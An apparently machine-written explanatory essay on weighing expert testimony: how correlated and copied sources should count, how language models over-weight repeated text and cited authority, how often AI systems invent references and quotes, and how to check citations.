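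A second expert's agreement adds evidence if the second expert is more likely to endorse the first expert's true claims than the false ones. The second expert might have run a separate experiment, or might have checked the first expert's reasons, looked for objections the first had missed and found that they failed. Suppose a professor of cardiology makes a claim with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises an even chance to 80%. If a colleague who checks her reasoning endorses 90% of her true claims and 60% of her false ones, the colleague's agreement adds a factor of 1.5 and raises the chance to 86%. A colleague who endorsed whatever she said would leave it at 80%, and a fully independent colleague as good as the professor would raise it to 94%.

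A small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members formed their opinions more independently. Goldman says he would not side with scientific creationists against evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous, because he assumes the creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a novice could treat experts as independent unless there was reason to think otherwise. Goldman rejects this default because two people in the same field have often learned from the same third person.

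David Coady, in *When Experts Disagree* (2006), objects that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose a patient thinks the professor is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or to be only guessing. If he starts with a 50% chance that the drug is safe, her saying so raises it to 70%. He then learns that an experienced nurse believes her. If the nurse would believe a good professor 80% of the time and a guesser 20% of the time, the probability rises to 82%, although the nurse has never studied the drug.

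This example is consistent with Goldman's formula. The nurse tends to pick good professors, so she is more likely to agree with the professor when the professor is right. That means she isn't a non-discriminating reflector. Coady's objection shows that people can meet Goldman's condition more easily than the guru example suggests. In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Lackey similarly argues that most people who rely on someone else's word still watch for signs that it is wrong, which the guru's followers never do. But however many nurses believe the professor, their trust can't raise the patient's confidence above 90%, because the professor is wrong 10% of the time even if she is as good as they think.

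### How many independent experts ten experts are worth

Most experts are neither fully independent nor mere followers. Statisticians use a formula to measure how much their agreement is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judgments and *r* is the correlation between any two experts' errors. The formula comes from the variance of the experts' average. If each expert's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* judgments has variance *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*. The effective number is the number of independent experts whose average would have the same variance. For ten experts with a correlation of 0.5, it is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8.

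| Experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.11 |

In Bara's model, the correlation *r* is the share of each report's error variance that comes from a common source, such as a flaw in the trial that everyone read. The effective number of independent experts can never exceed 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.5, a million experts count for no more than two independent ones, so finding one expert who uses different data helps more than finding another 90 who use the same data.

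The formula is exact only if the errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large and equally correlated. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.70 independent reports, compared with the formula's 1.88. Nobody knows the correlation for cardiologists, which is a bigger problem. Researchers could estimate it from past questions with known answers, by checking how often cardiologists made the same mistakes.

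Asking one language model the same question repeatedly also produces correlated answers. In an experiment by Bara, a small model read a memo about an invented company up to 32 times and estimated its revenue each time. When Bara combined 32 estimates as if they were independent, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 26% of the time. When the model instead read each of 16 memos with separate errors once, the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time.

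### Why anonymity makes this worse

Bara also proves that readers can't always tell copying from independent agreement from the reports alone. Suppose two reports say that a drug is safe, and each is right 70% of the time. A reader who started with a 50% chance that the drug is safe should raise it to 70% if one report copied the other, but to 84% if the two are independent. The text is identical in both cases, so the reader needs to know where the reports came from.

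Names supply some of that information. Three articles that quote the same professor by name contain one expert's opinion, but three that each quote "a person familiar with the trial" could be quoting one person or several. Take the anonymous quote from the earlier example, which was 65% likely if the claim was true and 35% likely if it was false. Three such quotes raise an even chance to 86% if they come from three independent people, but only to 65% if they come from the same person. A reader who thinks these two possibilities equally likely should arrive at 70%. This is much closer to 65% than to 86% because three quotes from one person are more likely to match than quotes from three independent people.

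Many news articles are copies of others. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used a program to compare 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The real share is probably higher, since the sample held only about 28% of the collection and missed many copies. Most of the real copies that the researchers examined were news-agency stories or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner. One unnamed official quoted by an agency can therefore appear in dozens of papers.

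Rewording makes copies harder to find. The program recognized 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues then tried counting how many of an article's names, figures and quotations were missing from an earlier one. This test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on which model had written them. But it caught only 17% of real pairs of articles that journalists had written from the same source, because journalists tend to add their own details.

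### Repetition and language models

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters weigh sources against repetition. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other things. The tables in each pair gave different but plausible values for one detail, such as a building's capacity. Each model saw every pair in both orders, first without sources and then with invented ones, and had to choose between the values. The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of each answer.

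All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one labelled as having no source available. Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. An academic title had only a weak effect, perhaps because a doctorate has little relevance to a building's capacity. Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when they had that option, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

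Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

| Evidence against the agency | Average shift towards the users' claim | Claim the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points | the agency's |
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 points | the users' |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | the user's |

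A single table naming two users contains the same evidence as two tables from different users, yet only the two tables reversed the preference. Showing one user's table twice adds no evidence, but it had nearly as much effect as showing two users' tables. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people behind it. They probably gave the second user too little weight when one table named both users, and they certainly gave the repeated table too much.

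Telling the models not to be influenced by simple repetition reduced its effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers also trained one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and told it to consider credibility. When a government agency opposed an unattributed table, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. Without repetition, the model's preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

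Schuster and colleagues tried this training on only one model and don't know whether it works with other kinds of text. It might also teach a model to ignore real corroboration. Before training, naming a second user in the same table had added little weight to a claim. After training, separate tables from two users had an effect closer to that of one table naming both. The main experiment is also artificial, because the models could not reason before answering or use background knowledge, and the competing claims were equally plausible. A model that reads a repeated falsehood about the moon landing has more to go on than who made the claim and how often.

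Metales and colleagues tested language models with short news reports of false claims about invented people. When given three identical reprints from different outlets instead of one report, Microsoft's phi4 accepted 90% of the false claims, up from 21%, and Llama 3.2 accepted 71%, up from 6%. Llama 3.2 accepted none of them when all three copies came from the same outlet. A note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no clear difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims after one unlabelled report and none after three reports with the note, but the note also made it reject true claims.

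A model can recognize that two sources are connected and still count them as independent. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 papers about the migraine drug erenumab. It correctly identified which of two new papers came from an independent trial in all ten attempts. But when it had to combine the evidence, it counted a later analysis of the original trial as independent support in all five attempts. It made the same mistake with two other treatments. In two further cases, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five to none. The study tested only a few cases, and the repeated attempts show only that GPT-5.5 was consistent.

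Newer models aren't reliably more sensitive to whether sources are independent. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, varied whether reports in a dispute came from independent observations. This moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55 and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol relied on track records instead, and reversed its choice every time the researchers swapped two sources' records.

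The best models can do the arithmetic. When Shao and colleagues stated how accurate and how correlated the reports were, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Telling them to count each source only once made their answers worse whenever a source's later reports added real information. The same instruction helped the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when the later reports added little or nothing, because Haiku had been giving those reports too much weight. A model should therefore try to find out how the reports are related rather than apply a blanket rule against counting repeats.

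### Better ways to learn what a field thinks

A survey avoids the reporter's selection problem because the organizers choose whom to ask before they know the answers. In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of more than 3,000 earth scientists that asked whether human activity contributes significantly to changing global temperatures. Overall, 82% of respondents said yes. So did 75 of the 77 specialists who published mostly on climate, but only 47% of economic geologists. A model that reports "what scientists think" has to choose which of these groups it is describing, and Anderson's ladder places the climate specialists higher.

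Only about 31% of the invited scientists replied. People with unusual opinions may be more eager to reply, but this distorts the result less than a reporter's search does. If 5% of a field dissents and dissenters are twice as likely to reply, they will make up about 10% of the replies. But the respondents' opinions may not be independent. A survey can show that 97% of a field agrees without showing how many separate lines of evidence led to that agreement.

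Systematic reviews collect and assess all the studies on a question, so they weigh evidence rather than the number of experts who agree. According to Krishna and colleagues, the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to medical reviews, tells reviewers to link several reports of one study while keeping the useful information in each. A review can still be biased if the published studies are a biased selection. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the US drug regulator's records. Of the published trials, 94% appeared to have positive results, but the regulator had judged only 51% of all the registered trials positive. Many of the others had never appeared in a journal.

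Assessment panels, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), bring experts together to judge the evidence and agree on a text. The members can explain why studies conflict, which a survey can't do, but they may leave out what they can't agree on. In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because the panel thought the research was too limited to put a number on it. A reader who saw only the range could have mistaken the omission for agreement that the risk was small.

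In a meeting, members may also defer to the most senior person, although Burgman's workshops found that the experts whom colleagues rated highly were hardly more accurate. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to prevent this by hiding names. Each expert privately answers a questionnaire, often with reasons. An organizer sends everyone an unattributed summary of the answers, and the experts can revise theirs. After two or more rounds, the organizer usually takes the median or average as the group's judgment. The organizer knows who the experts are, so their anonymity resembles that of a confidential source.

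Delphi usually beats simpler methods. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate individuals' answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and they warn that laboratory versions often differ from the original design. Many tests used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are a weak guide to how well a panel of cardiologists would do.

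In *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991), however, Fred Woudenberg found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods. He argued that experts converge mainly because seeing the group's answer pressures them to conform. Hiding names removes the influence of a famous colleague, but not that of the majority. Showing experts each other's reasons seems to help. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to improve the forecasts.

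In an early RAND study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, but by the end the highest was only a few times the lowest. Nobody could check whether the later estimates were closer to the truth. By the last round of any Delphi study, the experts have all seen the same summaries, so their answers are no longer independent, even if the group has become more accurate. If nine of ten cardiologists call a drug safe in the final round, a model should look up how many called it safe in the first.

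## Invented citations, quotes and experts

A model that wants to check an expert panel's first-round answers needs a citation that leads to them. In the drug dispute, the health website calls the blood-pressure drug safe and cites a journal paper. That kind of evidence can fail in four ways:

- The paper does not exist, which makes the reference a fabricated citation.
- The paper exists but doesn't support the claim, perhaps because its trial enrolled nobody over 75.
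- The website quotes a real professor, but she never said those words.
- The website quotes a cardiologist who does not exist.

Careless and dishonest people invented citations, quotes and experts before language models existed. Models make this easier because they can write a plausible reference or quotation without a real one to copy.

### References that models invent

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews and looked up the references. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist.

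Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. Across the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that did not exist, and only 31.8% had the title, identifier, journal, year and authors all correct. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Declining this often is still better than answering every time and inventing more references, because a fake reference harms the user more than "I don't know" does.

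The test may exaggerate the problem for ordinary claims. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself fabricated, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name. But the test was lenient in accepting any real paper, whether or not it supported the passage.

Even when models named a real paper and gave a working identifier, they listed the authors correctly only 51.7% of the time. In the other cases, they usually got the first author right and invented the co-authors.

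Searching greatly reduces invented references, though not in every setting. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no fabricated references in cardiology when the tools were asked for up to ten per search. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all of them after the eleventh in a list. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) found no errors in 44 references from ChatGPT Pro 5.5, but with so few references the true error rate could still be as high as 7%.

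Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten older search-equipped systems gave. For each system, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. This suggests that the pages never existed, though the archive may have missed a few real ones. The highest rate came from a Google research agent that gave 113 links per answer, so a long list of sources doesn't show that an answer was carefully researched.

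Training a model to search may make it invent more citations when it can't search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that, without internet access, three families of open models released in 2026 cited far more works, including more fake ones, than their 2025 predecessors. Its tentative explanation is that the newer models learned to cite while they had search tools and continued to do so without them.

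### Real papers that don't support the claim

A model that can search may be more likely to cite a real paper for something it doesn't show than to invent a paper. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations in three models' answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the other 15.9% it was the wrong paper, though that figure was 10.6% in a second grading.

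Models also overstate findings when they have the right paper. In one experiment in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), models judged whether any of a set of papers came close to answering a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper did. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two models drafted updates to cancer guidelines, and both often called modest treatment effects "practice-changing". One of them, a GPT model, also took the wrong data from studies 15 times and invented 12 studies.

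These errors are harder to notice than a fabricated title because a reader who follows the link finds a real paper on roughly the right subject.

### How many fakes reach print

Maxim Topaz and colleagues also audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

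Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, got a much higher figure by a different method. They measured how far the share of references whose titles matched no known work had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, the archive that the *Lancet* audit used, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of social science and law papers. They estimated that there were 146,932 fabricated references in four archives in 2025.

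The two results for PubMed Central are far apart. Assuming about 50 references per paper, the *Lancet* rate for 2025 is roughly one fabricated reference in 16,000, while Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is one in 370. The *Lancet* audit missed many fakes because it could only catch references that carried an identifier. Zhao and colleagues' method may overcount, because anything that made real references harder to match after 2022 would look like fabrication.

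Errors of that second kind can be very large. In January 2026, an audit of 50 survey papers about language models reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be traced. İlter retracted the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), after reading the references from the surveys' source files. The original program had garbled references while extracting them from PDFs. The corrected count was 13 fabricated references out of 9,012 (0.14%), 11 of them in two papers.

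A reader who picks a random reference from a medical journal should therefore still expect it to exist. The risk is concentrated in papers where one fake reference has already been found, and in references that come straight from a model's memory. A famous author's name does not show that a reference is real. When Zhao and colleagues matched the names on fabricated references to real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the researchers named on comparable real references.

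Journals publish many fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed computer science researchers and found that 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

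### Invented cases in court

Courts catch fabricated citations more reliably than journals do, because the opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every case. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early example, a New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Lawyers have continued to cite fake cases despite sanctions. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026. After learning that he had cited a nonexistent case, he promised not to do it again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of more than 1,400 cases in which courts have dealt with AI errors. He said that new decisions had levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter. The database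 includes cases involving people who represent themselves, and it can't show what share of all filings contain fakes, because nobody has checked the rest.

### Invented quotes and people

Invented quotations are much harder to count than invented citations, because databases list most published papers but none lists everything that people have said. The evidence therefore consists mostly of individual cases. According to Scientific American, a writer acknowledged in May 2026 that their book about AI's effect on public discussion, *The Future of Truth*, contained more than half a dozen quotes that AI had invented or credited to the wrong person.

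Invented experts have appeared both in obscure outlets and in well-known ones:

- Techdirt reported in June 2026 that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, within two months. None of the five existed.
- Waugh (2026), in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, described three widely published experts, promoted by public-relations firms, who appeared not to exist.
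- Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, exposed another in September.
- Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, tells of Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly a freelance writer, who warned Americans about war with Iran in a small Florida newspaper and several other publications. OpenAI found that he was one of seven fictitious authors in an Iran-based operation to place almost 100 articles.

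The people who invented Hoskins also produced the articles that a search would have found under his name in several places. Those articles looked like the kind of record that makes a named source better than an unnamed one, but the editors who published them apparently never established who he was. An unnamed cardiologist whom an editor has vetted can therefore be better evidence than a named one whom nobody has met.

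Even speaking to an expert may no longer be enough to confirm that the expert is real. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reports that expert networks, which connect clients with specialists, are adding identity checks and questions designed to trip up AI avatars.

### AuthorityBench

A model may also read fabricated citations that someone else wrote. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a test of how citations affect a model's answers. Its 220,564 prompts are made from 110,282 claims in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The prompts combine true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, with about 55,000 prompts for each combination. Each citation gives an author, a venue such as a journal, and a year. Every claim also appears without a citation.

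Seven models responded, four of them to a sample of about 15,000 prompts. A small model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct answer and labelled each response as containing a false statement or not. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in every model:

| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation | Increase over no citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 points |
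| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 points |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 points |

Journal prestige made almost no difference to error rates, which differed by 0.5 to 3.7 points across four levels of prestige, in no consistent order. In other experiments, though, prestige clearly affected which papers models recommended. The author's surname also mattered little. Wording mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats in five of the seven models.

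Khurana and colleagues interpret the errors as a failure to reason well under pressure from authority. That explanation is odd for true claims, because a model that tends to accept cited claims should make fewer errors on them. In Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini, fabricated citations also reduced errors on false claims, by 6.5 to 13.9 points. These three models seem to have become more likely to reject any claim that came with a fabricated citation. Phi-4 and the two Gemma models made more errors on both true and false claims, which neither a tendency to accept cited claims nor a tendency to reject them explains by itself.

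Real citations did similar damage, raising GPT-5.4 mini's errors on true claims by 15.6 points, compared with 19.6 for fabricated ones. At most about 4 of those 19.6 points therefore came from the citations being fake. But "real" meant only that the publication existed. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and all the real citations for general-knowledge claims, which were taken from Wikipedia, came from science, law and medicine. A true statement about a film could cite a real paper on cancer, so a model's objection can reflect the fact that the source doesn't support the claim. Fabricated citations also did the most harm on general-knowledge claims, with error rates of 35% to 77% on true ones.

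The grading adds more doubt. A model might give the excellent answer that a claim is probably true but the cited paper seems not to exist. Qwen3-8B had to give such an answer a single yes-or-no label and couldn't look the paper up. Two researchers also labelled 1,500 responses, but the reported 90.7% agreement is between annotators and doesn't show how often they agreed with Qwen3-8B.

Khurana and colleagues also write that every model did worst on true claims with a fabricated citation. Their figures contradict this, since Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24.1% of those prompts but on 42.2% of false claims with no citation.

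AuthorityBench shows that attaching a citation changes many models' answers, even when the citation is unrelated to the claim. It is weaker evidence that the models give citations too much weight. A better test would score a model's assessment of the claim separately from its assessment of the citation.

### What a fake should do to belief

If a model finds that the health website's paper on the blood-pressure drug does not exist, the paper no longer counts as evidence that the drug is safe, and the website looks less trustworthy. But the drug may still be safe, because an invented paper is not evidence of how the drug affects patients.

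The size of the change depends on how careful the model thought the website was. Suppose the model started with a 50% chance that the drug is safe and an 80% chance that the site is careful. A careful site endorses 80% of safe drugs and 20% of unsafe ones, while a careless site endorses half of each. The site's endorsement then raises the chance that the drug is safe to 74%. Suppose also that 1% of a careful site's articles contain a fabricated citation and 20% of a careless site's do, regardless of whether the drug is safe. Once the model finds the fake, the chance that the site is careful drops from 80% to roughly 17%, and the chance that the drug is safe drops to 55%.

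The model's estimate is now close to where it started, and well above the 26% it would reach if it treated the invented paper as equally strong evidence against the drug. The model should also distrust the site's other articles. Its view of the blogger's fainting calculation should not change, because her figures came from a different source. If her trial figures had come from the invented paper, her arithmetic would still be correct but would not describe real patients.

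Invented evidence can count against a claim when people invent it more often for false claims than for true ones. A company that had tested its drug on elderly patients would normally cite the trial. If it cites an invented trial, it probably has no real one with good results and might be hiding one with bad results. An invented paper is weaker evidence against a claim on a website that lets a chatbot fill in its references, because the chatbot may invent a paper even when a real one would have supported the claim.

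In AuthorityBench, true and false claims were equally likely to have fabricated citations, so the best policy was to ignore the fakes. The models did not have that information. If they have learned that invented references often accompany false claims, some of the doubt that the test counted as error was reasonable.

### Checking a citation step by step

The model should first check whether the work exists by searching for its exact title in several databases, such as PubMed, Crossref and OpenAlex. A failed search is a reason for suspicion, but the work may still exist. İlter checked 326 suspicious references by hand, and only the 13 already mentioned were fabricated. Most of the others were real papers, some of them missing from the databases, or reports and web pages that the databases don't cover.

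A successful search can also mislead, since Google Scholar sometimes lists a work only because other papers cite it. Xu and colleagues found a supposed 2018 paper on tampered computer chips that was listed this way and cited by a consistent group of authors. No copy existed, and the volume and page numbers didn't match the journal's own records. The model should look for the paper itself or the publisher's page for it.

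Next, the model compares the reference's authors, date and journal with those on that page. This exposes what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One gave the correct identifier for a real paper on a method called Self-Refine, but changed the title and invented the authors. A program that checked only the identifier would have approved it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a reference with a real title and venue whose listed authors were all prominent in the field, but none had written the paper. If the underlying paper is real, the model can correct the reference and carry on.

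The third step is to read the passage that is supposed to support the claim. For the drug, the model should check that the trial included people over 75, that it counted fainting, and that the paper's conclusion is as strong as the website's. Abstracts often leave out ages and side effects. A separate check afterward seems to help. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, the models' own checks rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims about papers and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones.

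For a quotation, the model's last step is to find the exact words in the original interview, recording or paper and read what surrounds them. "Safe at any age" means something else if the professor went on to say "at half the usual dose". If the model can't find the original, it shouldn't present the words as hers. It should also confirm that she exists through a source she couldn't have written herself, such as her hospital's staff list or a register of licensed doctors. Other articles that quote her are weak confirmation, as the art therapist's case shows.

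### What automated checks catch and miss

Programs can do most of the first two steps, but they make many mistakes. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested several kinds of checker on references to machine-learning papers, some correct and some with faults such as an invented title or the wrong authors:

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
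| Looking up the DOI, a permanent identifier | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| Database program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99% | 4% |

DOI lookups miss most faults because a fake reference may have no DOI or may use one from a real paper. With database search, GPT-5.1 caught more faults but also wrongly flagged more correct references, because it tended to reject a reference as soon as one search found nothing. The last row is a best case because Kim and colleagues developed the database program alongside the test.

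Because most references are correct, even a fairly low false alarm rate can produce more false warnings than true ones. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 references are faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about nine of them but would also flag about 159 correct ones, so roughly 95% of its warnings would be wrong. Running the database program and then Claude would flag about 10 faulty references and 37 correct ones, few enough to check by hand.

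A model's memory is least reliable for recent work. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for computer science references and found that 27.6% of those dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Most models in HALLMARK also made the opposite mistake, flagging real papers as fake because they had appeared after the models' training ended. A model should therefore search before citing or rejecting a recent paper.

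Ready-made tools for checking citations also make mistakes. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 of the bad ones. Common causes of the mistakes were errors in extracting references from PDFs and gaps in the databases.

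Dead links are easier to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works, the share of broken links in the models' answers fell from 4.9–16.0% to below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

None of these checks shows that the source supports the claim, so someone still has to open it. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study of only six people by Sohn, Hong and Park, found that participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. After opening a source, they accepted 58% of the answers when it matched and 16% when it was about something else.

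## How to summarize experts who disagree

Readers who don't open a summary's sources know the experts only through the summary, so a model has to describe the experts accurately as well as work out which one is right. For example, a model that has redone the blogger's calculation may be 85% sure that the blood-pressure drug makes more people over 75 faint. It should still give an accurate account of the professor who calls the drug safe.

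### Why a summary should include views the model doubts

If a model's confidence is accurate, answers it gives with 85% confidence are wrong about one time in seven, and a reader who never hears of the professor is unlikely to notice the mistake. The reader may also have information the model lacks, such as that the professor has treated the reader's father for ten years. And some readers need to know what the professor thinks whether or not she is right, because her hospital will follow her advice.

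A reader can judge an expert's view only if the summary gives enough detail about it. "One expert calls the drug safe" gives almost none. The reader learns more from "A professor of cardiology told an interviewer that the drug is safe at any age, but gave no reasons", which shows that she has relevant training and offered no argument to check. If the manufacturer pays her, the summary should mention that too.

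The model's own weighing of the experts still affects what it includes in a summary. A summary can't include everyone, and it should leave out a cardiologist who turns out not to exist. A view with little support should get less space, or none unless the user asks about it. Giving it equal space is false balance, presenting a minority view as if it had as much support as the majority view. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the sampled stories gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it. Most climate scientists held the first view, but readers of those stories could easily have thought the field was evenly split.

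### How news assistants handled their sources

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a large test of how AI assistants report the news. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them:

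| Type of problem | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Sourcing, such as a cited page that doesn't support the claim | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion confused with fact, or credited to the wrong person | 6% |

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of about 18% for the other three assistants. The questions included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may partly explain this. Gemini often wrote "according to" the broadcaster and then linked to something else, or to nothing.

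Several of the errors would mislead a reader about who holds an opinion. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis showing that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini cited an "expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities" on bird flu, although the BBC only reports what health experts think. In another answer, Copilot used an article about a radio debate that featured two opposing views and mentioned only one.

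A summary that leaves out a condition can mislead as much as one that leaves out a speaker. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or 11%. According to its source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of those events, so the proportion was 25 of 29, or 86%.

The broadcasters have an interest in these results, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how assistants use their work. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, so the broadcasters seem to have applied different standards or seen answers of very different quality. However, readers can check the individual errors without trusting the broadcasters.

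Assistants had also been improving. Among answers that the BBC rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The models behind those answers are now old. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still calling for accountability on the basis of the 2025 test in July 2026, and that 10% of people in a large survey used chatbots for news.

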